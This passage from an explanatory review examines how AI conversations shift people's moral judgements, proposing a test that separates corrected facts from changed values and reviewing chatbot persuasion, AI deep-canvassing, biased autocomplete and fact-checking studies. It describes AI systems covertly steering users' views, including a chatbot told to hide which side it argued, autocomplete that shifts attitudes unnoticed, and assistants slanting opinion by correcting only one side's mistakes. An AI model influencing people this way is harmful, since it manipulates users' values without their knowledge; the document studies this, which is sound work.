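Lilley and Wheaton attribute the shortfall to motivated reasoning. It was largest when the fact was unwelcome to the person's political side, but if people were simply bad at predicting their own reactions, it should appear whichever side the fact favours. Distrust of the source is a less likely explanation, because everyone was asked what a named source, such as NASA or the FBI, reported, and people who distrusted that source should have discounted the hypothetical figure too. However, answering for three different figures in a row may encourage people to vary their answers more. Lilley and Wheaton also included some opinions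 that aren't moral verdicts, such as whether humans are warming the planet and whether Michael Phelps is the greatest swimmer of all time.

If Ruth is like these participants, she'll probably move less than the formula predicts. Her predicted verdict is 52, but after reading the evidence on a plain page she might stop at 65. If an assistant gives her the same evidence and also dwells on wrongful convictions, that might lower her verdict by another 13 points, to 52. The test would then show no gap, even though the assistant had influenced her values. To detect this influence, the researcher also needs a group that reads the correction as a plain statement, which shows how people actually respond to a fact and not only how they say they would.

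### Other things that can open a gap

Each of the other explanations for a gap calls for its own check.

| What could produce the gap | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random variation, and extreme ratings drifting back towards the average | A group that answers all the same questions but talks to the AI about something unrelated |
| Other facts that came up in the conversation | A group whose AI discusses the death penalty for as long, with the same other facts, but leaves out deterrence |
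| People misjudging their own conditional verdicts | A group that reads the correction as a plain statement |
| Verdicts that don't follow credence in a straight line | An extra question beforehand about the verdict if the claim were as likely as not |
| Earlier answers influencing later ones | A group that receives the correction without giving conditional verdicts first |

People's moral ratings vary randomly more than one might expect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, mostly British, about six dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, and asked them the same questions again about a week later. On average, 49 per cent of ratings had changed, typically by about two points on a seven-point scale, and 14 per cent had moved to the opposite side of the question. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66.

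Given that correlation and a population average of 50, someone who first rates her support at 72 will on average rate it about 65 a week later, even if nobody has talked to her. That drop would account for nearly half of Ruth's 17-point gap. Random variation is larger still. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the difference between one person's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 21, so we can conclude almost nothing about Ruth as an individual from a gap of 17. The test works for groups, because a comparison between 300 corrected people and 300 controls would be accurate to within 3 or 4 points.

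Earlier experiments on AI and conspiracy theories don't always include a control group that chats about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues left it out when they tested whether an AI could argue for false theories as well as against them, because such groups had hardly changed their beliefs in previous studies. That is reasonable for beliefs about conspiracies, but moral judgments may be less stable.

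The other facts in a conversation are harder to deal with because there are so many. Conversations in the Costello experiments contained about 35 claims each, of which a dozen or so were checkable and relevant to the belief under discussion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people's attitudes changed more where they reported learning more, with a correlation of 0.85. The AI also fits the facts to what each person writes, so they vary from person to person. The AI in the comparison group would therefore have to tailor its other facts too. The researcher would also need to measure, before and after the conversation, people's beliefs about the facts most likely to come up, such as the rate of wrongful convictions and the cost of an execution.

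The same experiments on political action found no such link between learning and what people did (a correlation of −0.16). If a researcher also offered Ruth a petition against the death penalty, the formula might predict her rating well but be of little use for predicting whether she signs.

A person's verdict may not change linearly with their credence. Ruth might hold that the state must never kill without good evidence that killing saves lives. Her support for the death penalty would then stay at 80 while she was fairly confident of deterrence and drop to 40 once she wasn't. Her predicted verdict after the correction would be 40 rather than 52, which would account for 12 of the 17 unexplained points. The researcher should therefore ask what her verdict would be if the claim were as likely as not. An answer near 60 supports a linear relationship, and an answer near 40 supports a threshold.

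"False" can also cover more than one possibility, since executions might make no difference to the murder rate or might raise it. Suppose Ruth would support the death penalty at 45 if they made no difference and at 20 if they raised it, and at first thought "no difference" four times as likely as "raise it". Her V0 is then 40. If the assistant leaves her thinking the two equally likely, with her credence in deterrence at 0.3 as before, the prediction becomes 0.3 × 80 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.35 × 20, or about 47. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking participants for a verdict on each possibility.

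Finally, asking people what they would think if a figure were true may change the verdicts they give later. Lilley and Wheaton found that once people had answered such a question, most of the shortfall on it disappeared when they learned that the figure was true. The shortfall on a closely related question that they had not been asked beforehand was almost as large as ever. A week later, some of the shortfall had returned even on the question they had answered.

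Lilley and Wheaton present this as a way of reducing bias, but they wrote in their preregistered plan that an improvement confined to the question people had already answered would suggest that those people were trying to look consistent. That seems the better reading. Ruth may lower her rating to 52 because she remembers saying 40 and 80. Other research gives similar reasons for caution. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several ways in which a first answer can constrain a second, including a preference for whatever one has already chosen. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that merely thinking about one's reasons alters judgements about dilemmas.

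The best remedy is to ask only a random half of the participants for conditional verdicts and use their average prediction to judge the other half. Researchers would also need a separate pair of conditional verdicts for each opinion they want to test. In experiments with ordinary people and political elites, *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose attitudes usually go together.

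### Verdicts that survive the loss of their reasons

Ruth might accept that nobody has shown that executions deter crime, lower her credence that they do to 0.3, and still rate her support at 72. The gap would then be 20 points in the other direction.

Psychologists call an extreme version of this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". The definition goes back to *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In the best-known example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people immediately say that this was wrong and mention the risk of birth defects. When someone reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason, and eventually say that they can't explain it but know it's wrong. In *The Emotional Dog and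 its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) took such cases as evidence that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and construct the reasons afterwards.

If Haidt is right about Ruth, her V0 of 40 was sincere but mistaken, because her verdict never depended on deterrence. In that case, the correction removed a justification and left her values as they were. This outcome is harmless to anyone worried about hidden influence on values, but it also means the correction didn't improve her verdict.

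The evidence for moral dumbfounding is thinner than its fame suggests. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, pointed out that direct support came from a single study, which appeared only as a departmental report. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, a critical paper, imagines Cassie, who refuses a can of tuna from Bernie only because the fishing may have harmed dolphins. She is dumbfounded if she comes to share all of Bernie's factual beliefs, trusts him completely and still refuses because it "just doesn't feel right". Participants in dumbfounding studies may not meet these conditions. Someone told that Julie and Mark came to no harm may privately doubt it, or may think that they took a terrible risk and were lucky. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also argue that reasons can account for these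 verdicts.

The test helps here because it records credence as well as the verdict. If Ruth keeps her verdict and her credence is still 0.75, she didn't believe the assistant, and the formula predicts 70. Her verdict lacks its stated support only if her credence has fallen.

Even then, she may have had other reasons all along or have found new ones. To tell which, the researcher can ask for all her reasons at the start and again at the end. If retribution was on her first list, she probably overstated how much deterrence mattered to her. If it appears only on the later list, she has adopted a new principle to save her verdict, so her values have changed even though her verdict has not.

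In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Participants rarely changed their decision. In later work, Stanley and others found that people who kept their position often became more confident in it after reading many reasons on both sides. Some verdicts will therefore probably strengthen after a balanced conversation, whatever happens to credence. But the researchers added reasons without taking away the one a person had given, so these experiments don't show what happens when someone loses the belief she said her decision depended on.

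### Vivid facts and unsettled values

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth about a man who spent twenty years on death row for a murder he didn't commit. She already knew that courts make such mistakes, and her estimate of how often doesn't change. Her credence in deterrence also stays at 0.8. But she can't stop thinking about him, and her support for the death penalty falls from 72 to 50. According to the test, none of the 22-point drop comes from a change in factual belief. The assistant has influenced her values in the strict sense, because she now gives more weight to not killing the innocent.

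The influence may not have been a bad one. On full-information theories such as Brandt's, being properly informed includes picturing known facts vividly, so Ruth may now be giving innocent deaths the weight she would always have given them if she had thought about them clearly. The test can't show whether this or the critics' description is right. A researcher could check how stable the new weight is by asking Ruth again a month later, or after she has met a murder victim's mother. If her support goes back up to 70, her verdict depends on whose story she heard last, and it would be odd to treat either rating as her considered view.

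Other people have no settled value for the conversation to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round to see whether those who changed their answers between the first two had done so for good reasons, in which case the new answers should have lasted. People who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again, and only about a sixth of the changes came from people who said that reflection or discussion had altered their view of any of the dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that people whose judgements change arbitrarily may lack underlying values to guide them, though they accept that careless or imprecise survey answers could explain much of the pattern.

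*Lifting the Veil of Morality* reports an experiment in which a survey secretly reversed some of people's answers about moral principles and current issues. Many participants didn't notice.

For someone like this, V1 and V0 are partly made up on the spot. A researcher can check for this by asking for both numbers twice, a week apart, before any correction. Suppose Ruth says 80 and 40 the first time, and 60 and 25 the second. With a credence of 0.3, the first pair predicts 52 and the second predicts about 35, which is the verdict she eventually gave. The 17-point gap between the first prediction and her verdict was therefore within the range of her own answers. The conversation may have helped to form her values, so it would be wrong to say either that the assistant changed them or that it left them untouched. Helping to form them could be good for her, but it gives the assistant more influence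 over her than over people like her neighbour, who knew what he thought.

### Withdrawing the correction

The test can also be run in reverse, by retracting the correction. If the corrected fact was all that moved Ruth, she should return to where she started. Her original conditional verdicts predict 72 once her credence is back at 0.8. If the conversation had lowered those verdicts to 55 and 25, she would return only to 49, and the 23-point gap would mean that the conversation had a lasting effect on her beyond the corrected fact.

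A researcher can't honestly withdraw a true correction. The simplest alternative is to ask Ruth to suppose that a better study had found a deterrent effect after all, which amounts to asking for V1 again. Researchers could also use an invented country and tell participants at the start that its crime figures may change during the study. Or they could follow people after a real finding is discredited, for example when a journal retracts a paper that had changed many readers' minds.

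The experiments closest to a real withdrawal are those in which an AI first misled people. When the researchers revealed the deception, belief fell below its starting point. People were reacting to having been deceived as well as to the facts. Similarly, if Ruth heard that her assistant had been wrong about deterrence, she might discount everything else it had told her, including what it said about wrongful convictions. She would then return to 72, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that only deterrence had mattered. The researcher should therefore withdraw only the deterrence claim and say that the rest still stands.

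If Ruth's verdict doesn't return to what it was, that doesn't prove the correction influenced her values either. People tend to stick with their latest answer, and she may have found good new reasons in the meantime. Her credence may not go all the way back to 0.8, so the researcher should put her actual credence into the formula and compare her with people who never received the correction.

### Whether anyone has tested an AI this way

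A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that recorded people's conditional verdicts before an AI corrected a factual belief, though it may have missed one. The nearest equivalent is Lilley and Wheaton's experiment, but it involved no AI, and it measured conditional verdicts and real reactions to the facts mostly in different people.

The closest work with AI is *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). In one of its experiments, the researchers first surveyed people's values, such as how much they cared about the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. A persuader then tried to get each person to choose a particular proposal. The researchers note that persuaders could succeed by changing what people value instead of what they know, which is the distinction the fact-dependence test is meant to draw. But the persuaders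 were trying to influence a choice rather than correct a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that having to infer values from survey answers made their measurements noisier.

Running the test on a debunking dialogue would take little extra work. Existing experiments already measure belief before and after the conversation, which gives p. In the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, the researchers would only have needed to also ask participants beforehand how favourably they would see Jews if their theory turned out to be true, and if it turned out to be false. They could then have checked whether the 7-point rise among the most hostile participants roughly matched what those participants' own answers implied.

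## AI conversations that shift moral judgements without correcting a fact

An assistant could change Ruth's view of the death penalty without correcting any of her factual beliefs, by arguing directly about right and wrong or by telling her a moving story. Several teams have built AI systems that do roughly this. Their results indicate how far an AI can move moral judgements when no mistaken belief is at issue, so the effects of factual correction can be compared with them.

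### Chatbots that argue for stricter or more lenient judgements

For the experiment mentioned earlier, Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each read eight one-sentence descriptions of minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each act, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated it again. The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to shift their ratings, while for the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

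If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by pointing to the pressure the person was under or the chance of repairing the damage. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness by pointing to foreseeable harm or the duties of a role. The researchers told the chatbot never to reveal which side it was arguing for.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
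|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the further movement was not statistically significant in either direction. Their effect sizes, reported as Cohen's d (a change divided by a standard deviation), don't settle whether it did. For the stricter judgements after two weeks, the abstract gives 2.069 and the results section 2.269, and neither figure fits the reported averages. Ratings rose by 1.48 points, and their standard deviation was 0.90 at the start and 2.02 at the end. Dividing by the starting value, which gives the largest result of the usual choices, yields 1.65. Pooling the two values gives 0.95, the same as for the ratings just after the conversation,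 so on that measure the effect stayed the same size.

A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the average, could look just like persuasion. The table's results for the neutral conversations don't show this drift because they average high and low ratings together, and the opposite drifts cancel out.

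The researchers anticipated this objection and split the acts from the neutral conversations into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about did. So the chatbot probably did cause the immediate shift, although the neutral ratings may have held steady because people remembered the number they had just given. By the follow-up, ratings of the initially high-rated acts from the neutral conversations had fallen significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued down had stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two groups was narrowing. To show a lasting effect, they needed to compare the first ratings with the third, but they compared only the first with the second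 and the second with the third.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between moral ratings a week apart, which gives a rough idea of how much drift to expect. If the average act scores about 6, an act first rated 7.48 would score about 6.98 the next time, and one rated 3.19 would score about 4.15. Drift alone would then account for about three-quarters of the two-week fall and two-thirds of the rise. But that correlation comes from different people judging different cases, so the true share could be much smaller, and the 26 people in the stricter condition are too few to determine it.

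It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A reader given only one sentence about a manager and his relative has to imagine the rest. If the chatbot asks whether the manager was under pressure, the reader may picture a more forgivable act and judge it by the same principles as before. The researchers had chosen moderately immoral acts, which people in a pilot study were not very confident in judging, and the chatbot had no reliable effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved.

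### Chatbots that argue from duties or from consequences

Moral dilemmas state what will happen, so they leave less to imagine. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, treating some acts as wrong whatever good they do. The other was utilitarian and favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall.

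They measured people's leanings with a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. Participants judge 20 dilemmas about harming someone. In ten of them the harm does more good than bad, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten the harm isn't worth it, so both count against it. Let i be the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the harm, and c the share of the second ten. Then

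utilitarian leaning U = c − i

duty leaning D = i / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten pointless cases and five of the ten useful ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Her U is well above zero because the consequences change some of her answers, and her D is high because she mostly rejects harm when they don't.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. On a standardised scale, the duty chatbot raised the average duty leaning from −0.23 to 0.60, and it was still 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot raised the utilitarian leaning from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was still 0.44 two weeks later. So 72 per cent of the duty shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. Each chatbot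 left the other leaning roughly unchanged.

Regression to the mean can't explain these large shifts, because the researchers assigned people to a chatbot at random and the two groups moved in different directions. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some may have remembered what they decided about each case without changing how they would judge a new one. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that in all such dilemmas, a person may reject the harm because she doubts that it would do the promised good.

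Their second experiment tested whether the change spread to other questions. They assigned 274 Americans to the duty chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or no chatbot, then asked how much they agreed with 11 new policies and how likely they were to vote for each, on seven-point scales. The conversations had covered only the dilemmas. As before, each chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards the view it argued for, by 0.77 standard deviations for duty and 0.67 for utilitarianism. People with a stronger duty leaning were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the duty chatbot, by strengthening that leaning, lowered support for a law guaranteeing free choice on abortion by 0.52 points and willingness to vote for the death penalty by 0.30. The estimated effect on agreement with the death penalty, −0.20, was not significant. The utilitarian chatbot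 had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

If the 0.30 estimate is right, a chatbot can weaken support for executions without mentioning deterrence, innocence or punishment. But the estimate is of an indirect effect. The researchers multiplied the chatbot's effect on people's leaning toward duty by the link between that leaning and their votes. Only the chatbot's effect on the leaning comes from random assignment. The link with votes may partly reflect other differences, because people who reject harm in dilemmas may also differ in ways that make them oppose new policies.

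The shift also had an odd pattern across policies. It made people less favourable both to torturing terrorists and to restricting guns, and both to compulsory vaccination and to legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues explain this by saying that people who worry about doing wrong prefer not to act, so they reject anything new. Participants may also have just carried on calling things inappropriate after a long session of doing so. Either would have influenced their verdicts, but neither is much like adopting a new principle about punishment.

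### Stories and appeals to people's own values

Other researchers have had AI copy the methods of human campaigners. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, sympathetic conversation with someone, asks about their experiences and invites them to see things from another person's position. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI hold such conversations in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure.

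Immediately afterwards, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the immigration group and support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 higher, both small effects by the usual conventions. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.005).

It is unclear how much of the first effect this represents. Announcing an earlier version of the results, Costello (2025) wrote that 30 to 40 per cent of the shifts remained, which would be about 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations. But if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, 2.56 points is about 0.10 standard deviations, or most of the original effect.

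In an analysis of the transcripts, the exchanges that best predicted a change of attitude were those in which the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges didn't predict change. The stories weren't assigned at random, so people who were ready to change may have been more likely to hear one. Still, this is the opposite of the result in the debunking experiments, where the AI had little measurable effect without evidence. One immigrant's story gives a listener little information about immigrants in general, but it may lead her to imagine a person where she had thought of a category, as the drawings of slave ships did.

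Campaigners also try to match their arguments to what the listener already values. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) tested this with transgender rights. Americans answered a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,877 of them to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. They gave GPT-4o each person's answers and told it to argue for transgender rights in terms that person cared about. For example, it might cite medical associations' recommendations to someone who valued authority, or mention transgender veterans to someone who valued loyalty.

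Just after the conversation, people who had talked to GPT-4o felt between 3.9 and 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, depending on the statistical adjustments. Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, and their stated willingness to do things like sign a petition rose by about 0.25. More people dropped out of the conversation group (12.2 per cent) than the other group (1.5 per cent), perhaps because some disliked what they were hearing. Under the extreme assumption that every excess dropout would have responded as unfavourably as possible, only the effect on willingness to act would remain above zero.

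A week later the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The most careful estimate for warmth was 1.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.7. Crabtree and colleagues fairly conclude that there is little evidence the change lasted. But more than half of the participants didn't come back, and the interval includes both zero and the full original effect, so the change could have vanished or mostly survived.

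The matching was less precise than intended. According to another AI model's ratings of the transcripts, GPT-4o relied most on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations. It used both of a person's two main concerns in 36 per cent of conversations and neither in 16 per cent. People whose conversations matched their concerns warmed more than others at first, by up to 4.8 points, but the difference was gone by the following week. The study did not assign anyone to receive unmatched arguments, so the matching may not have caused the initial difference.

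This is a mild form of value influence. GPT-4o appealed to people's existing commitments and tried to persuade them that these covered transgender people. It also gave them facts, for example that some places lack laws against discrimination. Someone who already believes in equal treatment, and changes their view on learning that the law doesn't provide it, has applied that principle to a new fact. Without the fact-dependence test, the experiment can't show how many people did that and how many came to give fairness more weight relative to other concerns.

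### Frames and suggested sentences

In the defence spending experiment by Wise and colleagues, conversations with partisan chatbots seem to have changed participants' views of one budget but not their general attitude to public money. If the chatbots' appeals to fiscal conservatism had made participants more or less attached to thrift, their views on other spending would probably have changed too. But the researchers also asked about national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, and found no significant difference between the chatbots on any of them.

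Wise and colleagues' own figures don't support their further claim that more than half of the liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot reinforced their original position. Of those 62 people, 52 per cent kept the same rating, 37 per cent moved towards higher spending and 11 per cent moved towards lower spending.

An AI can influence people without holding a conversation. In a 2026 study in *Science Advances* led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, people wrote short essays on contested issues, including the death penalty, with an AI assistant that suggested sentence endings favouring one side. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the study had more than 2,500 participants, and the biased suggestions shifted opinions more than a list of ready-made arguments did. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about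 important topics* reports an average shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

The Transmitter reports that most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", and that warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. The researchers think the suggestions work because people write the biased view themselves, and people tend to come to believe what they have written. But according to PsyPost, attitudes also shifted among participants who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them must have some effect.

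This is close to Ruth's original situation, since she was writing a letter to a newspaper with an assistant's help. Suppose the assistant had offered to finish her sentence "The death penalty is" with "a cruel relic of another age". This would not have corrected an error or given her a claim she could look up. If it had told her about the research on deterrence instead, she would at least have had something to check.

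### Size and duration compared with factual correction

The studies use different scales, but dividing each shift by the full range of its scale makes most of the shifts roughly comparable. For instance, a move from 7 to 6 on a nine-point scale covers an eighth of the range, or 12.5 per cent.

| Conversation | What people rated | Shift at once | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking conspiracy theories (2024) | Belief in the theory | 12 to 17% | No measurable loss after two months |
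| Debunking antisemitic theories | Belief in the theory | 13% | About half left after five weeks |
| Debunking antisemitic theories | Warmth towards Jews | 1%, or 7% among the unfavourable | Inconclusive |
| Teng and colleagues, stricter | Immorality of an act | 16% | 19% after two weeks, partly drift |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient | Immorality of an act | 6% | 8% after two weeks, partly drift |
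| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people | 4 to 5% | 2 to 4% after a week, uncertain |
| AI deep canvassing | Prejudice against undocumented immigrants | 0.12 standard deviations | 3% after five weeks |
| Wise and colleagues, pro-spending against neutral | Preferred defence spending | 6% | Not measured |

Factual correction seems to have a larger and longer-lasting effect mostly because the comparison is between beliefs and attitudes. The debunking experiments measured belief in the exact claim that the AI had argued against, among people chosen because they believed it, so there was plenty of room for change. An attitude toward a whole group of people rests on much more than one claim.

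Two studies are the fairest to compare because both measured warmth towards a group on a 100-point scale. Correcting an antisemitic theory raised warmth towards Jews by about 1 point on average, and arguing for transgender rights raised warmth towards transgender people by 4 or 5. The direct appeal seems to have had the larger effect, but most people in the antisemitism study already rated Jews favourably, and those who didn't became 7 points warmer. In the transgender rights study, Crabtree and colleagues also found larger gains among colder participants, though only by about half a point for every 10 points of initial coldness. Their comparison group had no conversation, unlike the one in the antisemitism study, so some of the 4 or 5 points may come from having a friendly chat with an AI in which the desired answer was obvious.

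Whether a conversation concerns facts or values doesn't clearly determine how long its effects last either. The shifts in moral leaning that Lyu and colleagues produced had mostly survived after two weeks, whereas the information-heavy arguments about British policies had lost 85 per cent of their effect five to ten months later. The follow-ups came at such different times that any ranking would be a guess. Changes may look more durable when researchers ask again about the exact topic people had discussed. They did this for the conspiracy theories and the dilemmas, but the questions about prejudice against immigrants and support for transgender rights were more general, and the lasting effects were smaller.

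A direct comparison would need a single experiment in which some supporters of the death penalty heard only the evidence on deterrence, others only moral arguments about punishment, and others a story about one prisoner, in conversations of the same length. All of them would rate the same verdict on the same dates and answer the questions of the fact-dependence test. The closest so far is the study of Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, which compared arguments tailored to people's values with information tailored to their claims. But it measured belief in the claims, so it can't show which approach would change a moral view more.

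## Who chooses which errors an AI corrects

An assistant can push a population's moral views in one direction by correcting the factual mistakes that support one side and leaving the other side's mistakes alone. This selective correction works even if every statement the assistant makes is true and it never argues about right and wrong.

The research on deterrence is an example. The committee that found it uninformative contradicted both supporters of the death penalty who think studies have proved a deterrent effect and opponents who think studies have proved there is none. An assistant that mentions the committee only to supporters says nothing false, but it leaves the opponents' mistake uncorrected.

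### A hundred people and forty mistakes

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 support the death penalty and 50 oppose it. On each side, 20 people hold their view only because of a mistaken belief about the research, and would change sides if they gave up that belief.

| Whose mistakes the assistant corrects | Support | Oppose | People still mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50 | 50 | 40 |
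| Both sides' | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the supporters' | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Only the opponents' | 70 | 30 | 20 |

If the assistant corrects a share a of the supporters' mistakes and a share b of the opponents', the number of supporters becomes

50 − 20a + 20b.

An assistant that corrects 80 per cent of the supporters' mistakes and 60 per cent of the opponents' would leave 46 people in favour and 54 against. Real people give up their beliefs less readily than the people in this example. In the first debunking experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, 27 per cent of believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale. If the assistant corrected only supporters and 27 per cent of the 20 mistaken supporters changed sides, support would fall to about 45, which could still decide a close referendum.

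The final split doesn't show whether the correction was selective. If 30 supporters and 10 opponents had been mistaken, an assistant that corrected all of them would also have left 30 people in favour and 70 against. Detecting selective correction requires knowing which mistakes the assistant didn't correct.

When an AI corrects some mistakes and leaves others alone, people may become more confident in the ones it leaves. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite an experiment in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. Similarly, if an assistant corrects two dates in a woman's letter opposing the death penalty but doesn't comment on her claims about deterrence, she might assume it accepts them.

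### Decisions behind a correction

Before an assistant can correct Ruth, something has to settle five matters, whether a developer decides them or they emerge from training:

- which of her claims count as factual
- which of those claims the assistant checks
- which mistakes it mentions when she hasn't asked
- how it describes uncertain evidence
- whose word settles the question

Even researchers who are trying to be fair can find it hard to separate factual claims from moral ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct six economic misconceptions. One, that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one job fewer for citizens, is plainly a factual claim. Another was that the federal government should cut its spending when it gets into financial difficulty, as a household must. Economists can show that the comparison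 with a household is misleading, but whether the government should cut its spending also depends on what the money is for and who would lose it.

An AI assistant could easily check every claim in Ruth's letter, but if it found a dozen mistakes, she would be unlikely to welcome a list of them all. If it mentioned only the three most important, it would be choosing them by some standard that she can't see.

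An assistant can also favour a side more subtly, by how it words uncertainty. "There is no good evidence that executions deter murder" and "we can't tell from the studies whether executions deter murder" are both fair descriptions of the committee's finding, but the first sounds like a refutation. An assistant that used the first wording for one side's claims and the second for the other's would be slanted even if it made no mistakes. Uncertain answers can also mislead by accident. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each American party. ChatGPT's fact-checks made people less likely to believe true headlines it had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about.

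DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to persuade people of "the consensus view held by academic economists" and left the model to work out what that view was. Academic economists are a reasonable authority on whether tax cuts pay for themselves. They are a less obvious authority on another of the six misconceptions, that trade deficits "are bad", because people in a town that has lost its factory and shoppers who pay less for clothes may weigh the same facts differently.

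### The dispute over human fact-checkers

Journalists who check politicians' claims faced these problems before AI companies did. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused them of treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events had happened. They thought both habits came from assuming that facts are never open to interpretation. A fact-checker who assumes this will treat a politician's different reading of the facts as a lie.

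Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study that found high agreement among fact-checkers. According to the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, three leading fact-checkers agreed on 95 to 100 per cent of the claims in 2008 and 2012 campaign advertisements that at least two of them had checked.

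In the rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that fact-checkers might agree because they share a political bias rather than because they have all found the truth. He also distinguished verifiable facts from contestable claims about the causes of social events. "Executions deter murder" is such a claim, so on his view a fact-checker shouldn't rate it true or false. But a fact-checker could still rate the claim that research has settled the question, which is the mistake both sides make in the hundred-person example.

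Later studies suggest that both sides of this dispute were partly right. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten appeared in both. Where they overlapped, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about claims with middle ratings such as "Half True" or "Mostly False". Headlines based on a preliminary version of the study said that fact-checkers contradict each other. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, pointed out that Lim had split each rating scale into a true half and a false half, so neighbouring ratings could count as opposites. No claim was rated entirely true by one outlet and entirely false by the other.

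Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, using more than 22,000 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. Only about 6.5 per cent of the claims matched. The ratings were identical in about 70 per cent of those 749 matches, and after the researchers allowed for differences in scale, focus, wording and timing, they found only one real contradiction. Some ratings differed because the outlets disagreed about what a claim covered. For example, both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21 per cent pay rise. Snopes rated the claim that they had "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

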